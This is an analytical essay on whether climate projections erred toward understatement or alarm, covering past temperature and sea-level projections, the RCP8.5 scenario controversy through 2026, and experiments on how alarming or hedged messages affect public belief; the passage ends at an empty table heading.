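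Much of the pattern can be explained without scientific reticence. Modellers include the processes they can calculate, and some of those they could not calculate in 2007, such as faster ice flow and thawing soils, would have made the projected outcomes worse. An estimate that leaves them out will be too low whatever the modellers' temperament. Reticence matters afterwards, when they decide how prominently to state what is missing.

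### Agreement, vocabulary and the "pause"

In *Discerning Experts* (2019), Michael Oppenheimer, Naomi Oreskes and five colleagues used interviews and archives to study how scientists write assessments of acid rain, ozone loss and the West Antarctic ice sheet. Three of them summarized the book in an essay, much of which Curry reprints in *Re-evaluating the manufacture of the climate consensus*. They write that scientists feel a need to speak with one voice, which they call univocality. Scientists fear that officials will mistake open disagreement for ignorance and use it as an excuse to do nothing, so they look for statements everyone can sign. Scientists also believe that caution protects them, and they hesitate to give any estimate when the data conflict. The result can be a "least common denominator" conclusion that is weak or incomplete. Oppenheimer and his co-authors recommend that panels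 explain their disagreements and stop treating consensus as a goal.

Curry welcomes the recommendation but disputes the claim that the IPCC errs on the mild side. She argues that uncertainty runs in both directions and that panels have also neglected natural processes that could make future warming milder. She is right that seeking agreement can exclude estimates at both ends of a range. Interviews can show that scientists drop extreme results, but only by comparing projections with outcomes can we tell whether they drop the alarming ones more often.

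Pressure from critics may have affected the IPCC's vocabulary. From about 2006 opponents of mainstream climate science claimed that warming had stopped in 1998. According to Lewandowsky and colleagues, scientists had published more than 40 papers on the "pause" by 2014. In its 2013 report the IPCC called it a "hiatus", although the German government objected that the word was strongly misleading. Lewandowsky and colleagues checked all 31 of the 15-year periods between 1970 and 2014 and found warming in every one. They also showed 25 economists the temperature record, labelled as world agricultural output, and the economists rejected a claim that growth had stopped.

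Warming did not stop, but John Fyfe, Michael Mann and other climate scientists defended the weaker claim in 2016 that it had slowed for a while. In 2013 the IPCC lowered the bottom of its likely range for the warming caused by doubled carbon dioxide, from 2 °C to 1.5 °C, partly because of studies that used the recent temperature record. In 2021 it raised the bottom to 2.5 °C. These changes support the charge of understatement better than the word "hiatus" does, although the IPCC was following published studies and may simply have followed them too closely.

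Word counts are weaker evidence of understatement. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues found the IPCC's tone very cautious, but a cautious term is a fault only if the evidence justified a stronger one. In 2021, Florian Jehn and colleagues compared how often IPCC reports mention each level of warming with the probability of reaching it. They reported that warming of 3 °C or more received less attention than its probability warranted. This could be true even if every central estimate were perfect, because it concerns which outcomes the reports emphasize. Many researchers who study particular kinds of damage instead emphasized high warming by relying on RCP8.5, a very high emissions scenario.

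### Projections that held up

The best test of past temperature projections is *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), by Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, because they chose their cases by a rule. They searched for every paper from before the early 1990s that projected both global temperature and carbon dioxide, and added the main projections from the IPCC's first three reports. This gave them 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001, and they compared each one with the temperatures measured after its publication, up to 2017 at the latest.

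Warming depends partly on how much gas people release, which modellers can't be expected to foresee. Hausfather and colleagues therefore made a second comparison that allowed for it. Forcing is the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that greenhouse gases and other pollutants add to the climate. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.7 watts per square metre, so the warming implied for a doubling is

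3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing).

Suppose a model projected 0.3 °C of warming a decade from a forcing that grew by 0.6 watts per square metre a decade, and the world warmed by 0.2 °C a decade while the forcing grew by 0.4. The projection was 50 per cent too warm. But the formula gives 1.85 °C in both cases, so the model's physics was right and the error came from its assumed emissions.

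| Comparison with observations | Consistent | Too warm | Too cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming over time | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Warming for a given forcing | 14 | 2 | 1 |

Seven of the 17 projections missed, four in one direction and three in the other. That is about what unbiased forecasting would produce, and Hausfather and colleagues found no sign of systematic error in either direction. Stephen Schneider was an author of both a 1971 projection that was much too cool and a 1981 projection that was too warm. The 17 projections are not fully independent, since two papers by Hansen's group produced five of them, including four of the seven misses.

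Critics of alarmism often cite Hansen's 1988 "most plausible" scenario, which projected about 54 per cent more warming than occurred. But its forcing also grew 27 per cent faster than the real forcing. Adjusting for this difference (1.54 ÷ 1.27) leaves an excess of about 21 per cent, which is within the uncertainty. The critics are right that the scenario predicted too much warming, but it is poor evidence that Hansen exaggerated the climate's response to forcing.

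Several models from the 1970s came close partly by luck. They responded too strongly because they ignored the slow warming of the deep ocean, but they also left out every gas except carbon dioxide, and the two mistakes roughly cancelled. Most of the older projections assumed more carbon dioxide than accumulated. The *Copenhagen Diagnosis*, by contrast, listed the fast growth of emissions in the 2000s among the things that were worse than expected. Whether projections of emissions were too high or too low therefore depends on which decade's projections a critic picks.

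Researchers have re-checked sea-level projections in a similar way. In 1996 the IPCC projected that the sea would most likely rise by almost 8 centimetres over the next 30 years, and it rose by 9, according to *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, a Tulane University press release about a 2025 paper by Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues. But the IPCC underestimated the ice sheets' contribution by more than 2 centimetres. Since the total was only about 1 centimetre too low, its figures for the other sources must together have been about 1 centimetre too high. Törnqvist's result does not contradict Rahmstorf's, because Rahmstorf tested the reports of 2001 and 2007.

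The IPCC's 2013 projections, which included changes in ice flow, have done better. Sea level from 2007 to 2018 was "highly consistent" with them, according to *Evolution of 21st century sea-level projections from IPCC AR5 to AR6*. Camargo's 2026 paper, *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*, reported good agreement over 96 per cent of the ocean. The regional projections tended to overestimate the part of sea-level change that comes from added water, so the earlier error about ice may have reversed.

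The evidence from Arctic sea ice has also weakened. Record summer lows in 2007 and 2012 made a strong case that the models were too mild, but no September from 2013 to 2025 broke the 2012 record. Mark England and colleagues found in 2025 that the ice had declined very little over the previous 20 years, and that pauses of this length are not rare in model simulations. If natural variation can slow the loss of ice for two decades, it could also have sped up the loss before 2012.

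### Errors toward alarm

The IPCC's most embarrassing mistake was an exaggeration. In 2007 its working group on impacts wrote that the Himalayan glaciers would very likely disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. The date came from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had taken it from a 1999 magazine article, and no peer-reviewed study supported it. Glaciers hundreds of metres thick can't melt that fast. Reviewers had queried the passage before publication, but the authors kept it. The IPCC expressed regret in January 2010.

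The mistake counts against the idea that scientists always demand more evidence for dramatic claims. But it is a weak counterexample to Brysse and colleagues, whose claim is mainly about a different IPCC working group, the one on physical science. The date never appeared in the summary for policymakers, the most widely read part of the report. One bad sentence in a report of about a thousand pages is weak evidence of bias, as one low estimate would be.

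The models of 2019–2021 that projected too much warming are a more serious case, because physical scientists built them. In about a fifth of the new generation of climate models prepared for the IPCC's 2021 report, doubling carbon dioxide eventually warmed the world by more than 5 °C. Changes in how the models represent clouds caused most of the increase over the previous generation. When researchers ran these models for periods whose climate is known, some warmed too much in recent decades and others made the last ice age far too cold.

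The IPCC dealt openly with the "hot" models, those that project the most warming. It used several kinds of evidence to estimate future warming instead of averaging the models, which would have given a higher figure. Hausfather and others warned in *Nature* in 2022 that researchers studying the damage from climate change were still using the plain averages and so overstating it. But if Hansen's estimate of 4.8 °C of warming for doubled CO2 proves right, the IPCC discounted the hot models too heavily and understated future warming.

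### When the outcome falls inside the range

Sea level rose by a measured 3.2 millimetres a year, well above the best estimate and near the upper limit of the IPCC's projected range, according to Climate & Capitalism's *Oceans rising 60 percent faster than predicted* (2012). A critic can call this a miss against the best estimate, while a defender of the IPCC can say that the range contained the measured rate. But if a range is meant to contain the outcome nine times in ten, and outcomes fall evenly across it when the estimates are fair, the outcome should land in the top tenth only about one time in eleven. Landing there is moderate evidence that the range was too low. The rate was near the top of the ranges in two reports, but this counts as one piece of evidence because both comparisons used largely the same measurements.

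Hausfather and colleagues call a projection consistent with observations if the difference between the two could be zero, given the uncertainty in both. They also score each projection on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than assuming no change. The 2001 IPCC projection scored 0.81, but with only 16 years of data the true score could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.98. With uncertainty that large, almost any projection would pass the consistency test. The average score for all the projections was 0.69, which is better evidence of skill than the number judged consistent.

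A range can also mislead if readers think it covers more of the possible outcomes than it does. For sea level in 2100, the IPCC's 2021 report gives a "likely" range, which has at least a two-in-three chance of containing the outcome. Horton and Grandey point out that the IPCC gave no "very likely" range, and that the "likely" range alone may understate the risk of more extreme outcomes. Their own group combined ice-sheet models with expert judgements and got a very likely range of 0.5 to 1.9 metres under high emissions. A planner who reads "likely" as "almost certain" could build a sea wall too low even if the IPCC's figures are correct.

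The IPCC did add that a sea-level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 could not be ruled out under very high emissions. This was an improvement on its 2007 report. Kopp et al., in *Communicating uncertainty and ambiguity*, reviewed how earlier reports had handled such uncertainty, partly to inform the new approach. But "cannot be ruled out" has the same weakness as the biologists' 1983 statement that human extinction "cannot be excluded".

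### The record by variable

| Variable | What the comparisons show | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Global temperature | Of 17 projections from 1970–2001, 10 matched, 4 were too warm and 3 too cool; some models of 2019–2021 ran too hot | None overall |
| Sea level | 1990 projection too high, 1996 slightly low, 2001 and 2007 clearly low, 2013 close so far | Low in the 2000s, small since |
| Arctic summer ice | Shrank faster than in the models up to 2012, but little over the 20 years to 2024 | Low at first, now doubtful |
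| Ice sheets | 1996 estimate more than 2 centimetres too low over 30 years; the steady rate assumed in 2007 too low | Low, possibly reversed in recent projections |
| Impacts | Himalayan date far too early; rainfall in wet regions intensified faster than predicted; carbon from thawing soils left out | Mixed, with few numbers to check |

The sea-level and ice-sheet rows of the table largely reflect the same mistake, because ice accounted for much of the error in sea level. If scientists understated their projections out of a general dislike of drama, their temperature projections should also tend to be too low, since temperature is the most closely watched number in the field and the one critics attack most. But some temperature projections have been too high and others too low.

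## The high-emissions scenario RCP8.5 and the charge of alarmism, 2011–2026

Climate modellers have a fairly good record on the physics of warming, but a projection also needs an assumption about how much carbon dioxide people will release. Since about 2017 the charge of alarmism has centred on one such assumption, a very high emissions scenario called RCP8.5. In April 2026 the scientists who design these scenarios judged that such high emissions were implausible. A month later President Trump said that the UN's climate panel had admitted its projections were wrong.

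### From emissions to a temperature

Energy modellers calculate how much coal, oil and gas people would burn under given assumptions about population, income, technology and policy. The world now releases about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and oceans and plants absorb roughly half of that. Each 7.8 billion tonnes that stays in the air raises the concentration by one part per million, so the concentration rises by about 2.5 parts per million a year.

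The concentration determines the forcing, or added heating, at about 3.7 watts per square metre for each doubling of carbon dioxide. Under RCP8.5 the concentration reaches about 940 parts per million in 2100, compared with 280 before industrialization. That is 1.75 doublings, or about 6.5 watts per square metre. Methane and other pollutants add the remaining 2, which makes the 8.5 in the name. (RCP stands for "representative concentration pathway", and some people mistake the 8.5 for a temperature.)

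If a doubling of CO2 eventually warms the Earth by 3 °C, a forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre would eventually warm it by about 7 °C. Much of that warming would come after 2100, because the deep ocean takes centuries to heat up. In 2013 the IPCC projected 4.3 °C of warming in 2081–2100 under RCP8.5, with a likely range of 3.2 to 5.4 °C (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, *Factcheck*, Carbon Brief, 2026).

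For that 2013 report, modellers fed the concentrations straight into their climate models instead of calculating them from emissions. About half of the modelling groups could not simulate how land and sea absorb carbon, according to Carbon Brief's *How carbon cycle feedbacks could make global warming worse*. RCP8.5's emissions are therefore an estimate of the emissions needed to reach 940 parts per million. If warming makes forests and oceans absorb less carbon, smaller emissions could produce the same concentration.

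### How a high-end case became "business as usual"

Detlef van Vuuren of Utrecht University led the team that proposed the four RCPs in 2011 (Cockerill 2026, *Scientists Rule Out a Worst-Case Climate Scenario*). The team took RCP8.5 from the published "baseline" scenarios, where it stood at about the 90th percentile. That does not mean it had a one-in-ten chance of happening, because the percentile depends on which scenarios modellers chose to explore, and every baseline assumes that governments never adopt climate policies.

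Under RCP8.5, carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use grows fivefold, partly because people turn coal into vehicle fuel when oil runs short. The scenario looked less strange in 2011 than it does now, because global emissions had grown by 30 per cent in a decade and coal use by nearly 50 per cent, and clean energy was expensive in most countries.

"Business as usual" can mean a world without climate policy or what will probably happen if nothing much changes. RCP8.5 was one extreme version of a world without climate policy. Its creators wrote that "no likelihood or preference is attached" to any of the scenarios, according to a 2019 Carbon Brief article quoted in Media Matters' *Right-wing media are using an IPCC climate scenario revision*. But many researchers presented it as the expected future. In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster partly blame a breakdown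 in communication between the energy modellers who write scenarios and the climate scientists who use them.

Climate scientists also had a practical reason to prefer the scenario. Strong forcing makes the effect of greenhouse gases easier to distinguish from random variation in the weather, so studies can detect changes that they would miss under a milder scenario. Around 2017 modellers replaced RCP8.5 with a similar scenario, SSP5-8.5, which most modelling groups ran. Researchers who study crops or floods depend on simulations that climate modellers have already run, so the modellers' preference for a high-emissions scenario carried over into research on damage.

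Journalists were not the only ones to mislabel RCP8.5. Michael Liebreich, an energy analyst, complains in *RCP 8.5 is officially bollox* about the US National Climate Assessment, which much American climate planning relies on. The assessment estimated the economics of climate action by comparing costs under RCP8.5, which has 12.3 billion people in 2100, with costs under RCP4.5, which has 8.7 billion. The extra 3.6 billion people account for some of the difference in emissions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of climate policy.

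### Coal, and the quarrel over the label

In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi of the University of British Columbia argued that the "return to coal" in RCP8.5 was "exceptionally unlikely". The scenario would burn more coal than the world's recoverable reserves. Reserves are only deposits that companies can profitably extract with present technology, and they grow when prices rise, so this objection was not decisive by itself. Coal use levelled off in the 2010s, which was better evidence against the scenario, and over the past decade emissions have followed RCP4.5 more closely than RCP8.5.

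In a January 2020 comment in *Nature*, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked their colleagues to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one. They thought exaggerating its likelihood could make the problem look hopeless and lead to bad planning. On existing policies they expected about 3 °C of warming by 2100, which they called "a catastrophic outcome". The New Republic's *We're Debating Climate Predictions While Rome Burns* describes how others, including the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a Washington think tank sceptical of climate warnings, used the comment to argue for acting slowly.

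Gavin Schmidt, the director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, replied on the blog RealClimate that dropping the phrase "business as usual" was fine with him but "just not very substantive". He noted that the IPCC had already suggested dropping it. The phrase did not affect the physics, but readers deciding how much to worry, or how high to build a sea wall, relied on it to judge how likely the outcome was.

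Later in 2020 Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended the scenario in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They found that the total carbon dioxide released since 2005 was within 1 per cent of the RCP8.5 figure. Hausfather and Peters (2020) answered in the same journal with *RCP8.5 is a problematic scenario for near-term emissions*.

Cumulative emissions are a weak test of a scenario so early in the century. Suppose emissions start at 40 billion tonnes a year on two paths, then stay flat on one and grow by a billion tonnes every year on the other. After ten years the totals differ by only 11 per cent. After 75 years the growing path has released nearly twice as much. Schwalm's group had shown that RCP8.5 described the recent past well, but that was no reason to expect its coal boom later in the century.

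In 2021 the Canadian research centre PCIC reviewed the continuing dispute in *Should the RCP 8.5 Emissions Scenario Represent "Business as Usual"?* That year Christopher Field, a former leader of one of the IPCC's working groups, and Marcia McNutt, then president of the US National Academy of Sciences, were still defending the "business as usual" label. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist and the scenario's most persistent critic, quotes them in his post *RCP8.5 Is Officially Dead*. In 2022 he, Ritchie and Matthew Burgess argued that the scenarios closest to recorded emissions led to 2–3 °C of warming by 2100. Pielke is right that senior scientists kept using the phrase after colleagues had explained in *Nature* why it misled people.

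### The 2026 scenarios

The ScenarioMIP committee designs the scenarios that climate modelling centres run together. In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues set out seven new ones in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They wrote that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible" because of the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy, and recent emissions.

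The committee counts a scenario as plausible if its likelihood is more than negligible, and it calls plausibility "a subjective judgment". It also judged plausibility under an artificial condition, leaving out any damage that warming would do to economies. It published no probabilities, arguing that calculating them requires choices that researchers do not agree on.

The new highest scenario, called High, describes a world in which countries weaken or abandon climate policy, nationalism blocks cooperation and renewable energy stops getting cheaper. Van Vuuren and his colleagues state that it is not a "business-as-usual" scenario. In it, the world burns more coal, oil and gas than its known reserves, but the committee does not regard exceeding reserves as proof that a scenario is impossible, because the estimated resources still in the ground are much larger than the amount burned.

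ScenarioMIP released the final emissions data on 1 September. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) ran old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model.

| Scenario | Carbon dioxide released, 2024–2100 | Median warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5, highest in the previous set | 7,600 billion tonnes | 4.7 °C |
| SSP3-7.0, next highest in the previous set | 5,140 billion tonnes | 3.7 °C |
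| High | 3,820 billion tonnes | 3.3 °C |
| Medium, with 2025 policies frozen | 2,814 billion tonnes | 2.9 °C |
| Very Low | 310 billion tonnes | 1.6 °C |

The top of the range of projected warming stayed between 4.6 and 4.9 °C through three generations of scenarios, then fell to 3.3 °C. The most optimistic scenarios have also been dropped. In the Very Low scenario, warming now exceeds 1.5 °C, the more ambitious of the limits that governments set in Paris in 2015, and peaks at about 1.8 °C before falling.

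Pielke calculated in April that carbon dioxide emissions under High would be 41 per cent lower than under SSP5-8.5, and in July that they would be 53 per cent lower. The April emissions were placeholders, and van Vuuren's group had written that the final ones would depend on modelling still under way, but CEI's *RCP8.5* presents the two figures as a retreat in stages. Hausfather's totals put emissions under High 50 per cent below those under SSP5-8.5.

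Climate advocates and their critics explain the fall differently. Andrew King of the University of Melbourne, one of van Vuuren's co-authors, wrote that "We have averted the worst climate future once thought possible." CEI argues that RCP8.5 was never a plausible picture of a world without climate policy, so no such future was averted.

Hausfather, Peters and Forster offer a better estimate of how much policy and technology have reduced expected warming. The average baseline scenario led to about 3.5 °C by 2100 and current policies lead to about 2.8 °C, a reduction of about 0.7 °C. Measured from RCP8.5, the reduction is 1.7 °C, but the additional 1.0 °C comes from starting with an extreme case. The true reduction may be somewhat larger than 0.7 °C, because the baselines they averaged already included some of the fall in clean-energy costs. Climate Action Tracker, a group that monitors government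 policies, lowered its warming projection from 3.6 °C in 2015 to 2.6 °C in 2026.

### The executive order, the president's post and the press

American conservatives took up the academic dispute. Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's plan for a second Trump term, called for the next administration to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from using "unrealistic climate scenarios", including those built on RCP8.5. In May 2025 Trump signed an executive order on "gold standard science" that cited the scenario as an example of how the previous administration had misused research. The order called RCP8.5 a worst case with highly unlikely assumptions about coal, and said scientists had warned that "presenting RCP 8.5 as a likely outcome is misleading". Its description of the scenario was fair, and close to what Hausfather and Peters had written.

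Trump's post of 16 May 2026 was much less accurate. He began with "GOOD RIDDANCE!" and claimed that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee just admitted that its own projections (RCP8.5) were WRONG!" He contrasted "Climate Alarmism nonsense" with his administration, which he described as devoted to truth and science.

McSweeney and his two co-authors corrected him three days later. The IPCC had published no such admission. It does not create, own or retire scenarios, and the ScenarioMIP committee had treated the IPCC's comments like those of any other reviewer. The next IPCC report to draw on the new scenarios is due in 2028 or 2029, according to Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios*. The Associated Press also published a fact check that explained why scientists include unlikely cases.

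Hausfather co-wrote the Carbon Brief article, and van Vuuren's group had cited his 2020 comment when it called the old emissions implausible, so he was defending climate science against a distorted version of his own criticism. This gives him credibility on the subject, but several of the best-known rebuttals of Trump therefore come from him and his co-authors.

Like Trump, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union credited the wrong body, in an article headlined *Why the IPCC seems poised to eliminate its most extreme emissions scenario*. The confusion is easier to understand because the IPCC had published the temperature projections for RCP8.5.

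Conservative outlets went further. The *National Review*'s editors declared that science had "Spoken Against Climate Alarmism", and *The Australian* reported that scientists had "quietly scrapped" apocalyptic forecasts. A writer for The Blaze described researchers making scenarios for "activist propaganda". The word "quietly" is wrong, because the committee began work at a meeting in June 2023, held public webinars that September, sent a draft to about 80 reviewers, and then twice invited comments from anyone.

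Sympathetic outlets also slanted the story. A contributor to Common Dreams wrote that science had provided a map of dangerous futures, "people changed course, and the map refreshed accordingly". This account leaves out the scientists who had misread the earlier scenarios. The New Republic compared the conservative celebrations with a 1991 advertisement by a coal and utility front group, "Doomsday is cancelled. Again." But its writer conceded that people had misrepresented the scenario as "business as usual".

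### Which parts of the warning were overstated

The temperature estimate has held up. The IPCC estimated that the world would warm by 4.3 °C if the concentration followed RCP8.5. Van Vuuren's group changed their view of whether it would, but their paper gives no reason to change the estimate. Hausfather ran SSP5-8.5 through a simple model and got 4.2 °C for 2081–2100, compared with the IPCC's 4.4 °C. This agreement is not an independent check, because other researchers had calibrated the model to the IPCC's 2021 assessment. The record of older temperature projections is stronger evidence, and it shows no general tendency to overestimate warming.

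Warnings based on RCP8.5 were often overconfident, mainly because they called the scenario "business as usual." That phrase implied a likelihood that the scenario's creators had declined to assign. The critics are right about this, and researchers and officials made the mistake as well as reporters.

The critics are also right about emphasis, and misplaced emphasis probably did more harm. A paper that reports only what happens under RCP8.5 leaves readers unaware that this case is about 1 °C warmer than the average no-policy scenario. A study of the worst case is useful when its title and summary identify it as the worst case.

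Trump's policy conclusion does not follow. Current policies are still expected to lead to nearly 3 °C of warming, which is a reason to cut emissions for anyone who would have worried about 3 °C before. Hausfather and Peters wrote in 2020 that the case for limiting warming "does not depend on having a 5°C counterpoint". Hausfather and his co-authors find it ironic that Trump celebrates the end of a high-emissions scenario while rolling back climate policy and ordering coal plants to stay open, steps that roughly match the start of the new High scenario.

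Some older arguments for climate policy need recalculating. If a government agency justified a rule by comparing the damage under RCP8.5 with the damage under a low scenario, it overstated the benefit, because the world was probably not heading for RCP8.5. Madison Condon, a law professor at Boston University, fears that officials will instead try to discredit every paper that used RCP8.5. That would be a much larger error, since many of those papers also used milder scenarios.

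The new scenarios could be misused in the same way. Van Vuuren's group wrote that even Medium should not count as the "most likely" future. Yet *The worst climate future is less likely* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports scientists describing a 3 °C scenario as roughly the path society is on, and van Vuuren told Carbon Brief that the world is heading for 2.5 to 3 °C. When experts publish scenarios without probabilities, readers assign their own. A rough probability, labelled as a judgement as Stephen Schneider recommended, would have made this less likely.

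### Severe warming from lower emissions

In August 2026 the Trump administration proposed to amend the latest National Climate Assessment by removing most references to RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5, partly because neither is an expected scenario. In *The Worst Case Is Still on the Table*, Andrew Dessler (2026), a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, called this a serious mistake, arguing that ruling out an emissions path does not rule out the temperature it would lead to.

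Chris Smith, another of van Vuuren's co-authors, made the same argument to The New Republic. The climate may be more sensitive than the best estimate, or forests and soils may release more carbon than expected. Van Vuuren told the magazine that such feedbacks could bring warming "similar to the old RCP8.5" even under the High scenario. The climate scientists Richard Betts and Ken Caldeira had earlier argued that nobody could completely rule out the RCP8.5 concentration, according to a post on Skeptical Science.

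Hausfather calculated a 5-to-95 per cent range of 2.6 to 4.4 °C for warming in 2100 under the High scenario. Reaching the old central figure by then would therefore take both a retreat from climate policy and a climate that responds unusually strongly to emissions. It becomes much more likely after 2100.

| | Chance of more than 4 °C by 2100 | Chance of more than 4 °C by 2150 |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | About 3% | About 25% |
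| High | More than 5% | About 60% |

In September 2026 he revived Schneider's dice metaphor in *My new NYT op-ed on climate change risk*, writing that the world could end up at 4 °C if it threw sixes on the climate dice. The chance of throwing two sixes is 1 in 36, which happens to be close to his 3 per cent for Medium. The UN Environment Programme reached a similar view by a different method. In October 2026 it estimated a 10 per cent chance of more than 3.4 °C by 2100 under current policies, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Worst-Case-Szenarien*.

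Given these odds, Johan Rockström, the director of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, was too reassuring when he told the Los Angeles Times that the future "cannot be as bad as we thought". The World Climate Research Programme, the UN-backed body that oversees the scenario work, is more careful, and warns in its *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* that warming could still exceed 4 °C by 2100.

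Defenders of RCP8.5 can take Dessler's objection too far, because the old scenario had unlucky cases too. In Hausfather's calculations, the top of its range was 6.5 °C in 2100, about two degrees above the top of the range for High, so the danger has fallen but not gone away. Schmidt has also argued that ice-sheet models respond too weakly to warming, so an unrealistically high forcing might produce more realistic melting. That could be true, but modellers who use one error to offset another should say so, and readers can't tell whether the two cancel.

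Sorting results by temperature would meet most of the objections on both sides. The IPCC already did this for many results in 2021, reporting what heat waves or rainfall look like at 2, 3 or 4 °C. The effect of 4 °C of warming on a harvest depends mostly on the warming itself and much less on the scenario that produced it, although a faster rise leaves farmers less time to adapt. The National Climate Assessment could drop the RCP8.5 label and keep the findings. Deleting them would leave a city planner with no account of an outcome that has perhaps a one-in-four chance of happening by 2150 if today's policies never change.

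## What experiments show about alarm, caveats and credibility

Stephen Schneider assumed that scientists lose the public's attention if they include every caveat, and his critics assumed that people stop trusting scientists who sound the alarm. Psychologists have tested versions of both ideas by showing people different forms of a message and comparing their answers.

Experimenters often report the result as *d*, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. At *d* = 0.2, which psychologists call small, a random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the other about 56 per cent of the time. The figure would be 50 per cent with no effect, and it is 71 per cent at *d* = 0.8, a large effect.

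### Does alarm make people doubt?

The best-known evidence that alarm backfires is *Apocalypse Soon?*, a 2011 paper by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer of the University of California, Berkeley. They reasoned that many people believe the world is basically fair and stable. A forecast in which innocent children suffer threatens that belief, and people may protect it by doubting the forecast.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes a first experiment in which 97 students read an article that opened with data from the IPCC. Half read a version that ended with apocalyptic consequences, and the rest read one that ended with possible solutions, such as new technology. Readers of the grim ending became more sceptical about global warming, especially if they believed strongly in a just world. Readers of the hopeful ending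 became more open to the evidence.

In the second experiment, 45 volunteers, recruited online, unscrambled sentences. Half got sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and half got ones such as "Often, justice will not prevail". Everyone then watched two campaign videos, one of which showed a train speeding towards a small girl. Kaplan reports in *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* that the volunteers with the just-world sentences ended up 29 per cent more sceptical than the others and 21 per cent less willing to cut their carbon footprint.

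The second experiment shows only that people's beliefs affect how they respond to an alarming video. It had no group that saw a calmer one, so it can't show that alarm backfires. The first did compare messages, but their endings differed in how hopeful they were as well as how dire. In a later summary of the work, Willer and his colleagues wrote that dire messages reduced scepticism among people who believe in a just world when the messages also offered a solution, and raised it when they did not. Hopelessness may therefore have caused the rise in scepticism.

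Both experiments were also very small. Even the larger one, with about 48 people in each group, had only about a one in six chance of producing a statistically significant result if the true effect was d = 0.2. The measured difference would have to reach about d = 0.4 to be significant, so any significant result would make the effect look at least twice its real size. Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, themselves called the 2011 studies underpowered and proposed to repeat them with 6,860 people, 48 times as many.

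Findings in favour of alarm have been fragile too. In 2018 Chris Skurka and colleagues reported that a threatening message about climate change made young adults see more risk and feel readier for activism. In *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same materials and a similar sample but did not find those effects.

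In a much larger test, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*) tried 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries and measured four outcomes. The team collected the data online between July 2022 and July 2023 (Doell et al., 2024, *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration*).

| Outcome | Most effective of the 11 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
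| Belief in climate change | Making the problem feel closer | 2.3% |
| Support for climate policy | Writing a letter for a child to read in the future | 2.6% |
| Willingness to share information on social media | A "doom and gloom" message | 12.1% |
| Effort on a task that planted trees | None | None |

The frightening message was the most effective only at getting people to share, by far the easiest action. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* reports that on the tree-planting task, about half of the 11 messages had no effect and the rest made people do less. In an article on the website Resilience, members of the team imagined a person who skips voting because they think everyone is doomed and posts catastrophic memes instead, and wrote that this was "pretty much what we found".

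Schneider was therefore probably right that scary scenarios spread, at least among people who already accept the science, since most of the effects were confined to them. Keith Gaby of the Environmental Defense Fund, which made the videos in Feinberg and Willer's second experiment, similarly replied to Kaplan that strong messages have a place in "activating people who are already with you". But people in the 63-country study said only that they were willing to share, and trust in scientists was not one of the four outcomes, so the study can't show whether sharing more of these messages would reduce that trust.

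*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) examined the strength of the wording more directly, using online convenience samples totalling 10,527 people. Some read that scientists agree that humans are changing the climate, and others also read that scientists agree it is a crisis. The plain message corrected many people's ideas of what scientists think (d = 0.47), but it barely raised their own belief (d = 0.06 to 0.10) and did not directly raise support for public action. Adding the statement about a crisis made no difference, which is evidence against both the view that the word "crisis" rouses the public and the view that it repels them.

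Two studies from 2026 try to distinguish fear that motivates people from fear that paralyses them, though each finding rests on a single study. *Fear motivates and dread stalls*, from Britain, measured ten emotions that people already felt. Those who felt fear were more likely to support climate policy, while dread was not linked to support. The researchers say that future work must test whether fear causes the support, so the title goes further than the data support.

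O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden (2026), in *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*, showed 521 people posts in a simulated social-media feed. Those who had first received an "inoculation", a short lesson in spotting manipulative content, rated doom posts as considerably more manipulative than the others did (d = 0.68), whatever their political leaning. People who saw more manipulation in the posts also had weaker intentions to act. This suggests that audiences can learn to distrust alarm, but people who have just been taught to spot manipulation are likely to find some, so the study is weak evidence of how untaught readers react.

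### Do caveats cost trust?

The evidence on caveats is better. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the live BBC News website.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature since 1880. Some saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third group read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The later experiments varied the width of the range and the wording, and the fourth used migration, a subject on which the British disagree. The table pools the results of all four experiments. If answers follow a bell curve, the percentages give the chance that a random reader of the caveat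 reacts more strongly than a random reader of the figure alone.

| Reaction, compared with readers of the bare figure | Range beside the figure | Sentence saying it could be higher or lower |
|---|---|---|
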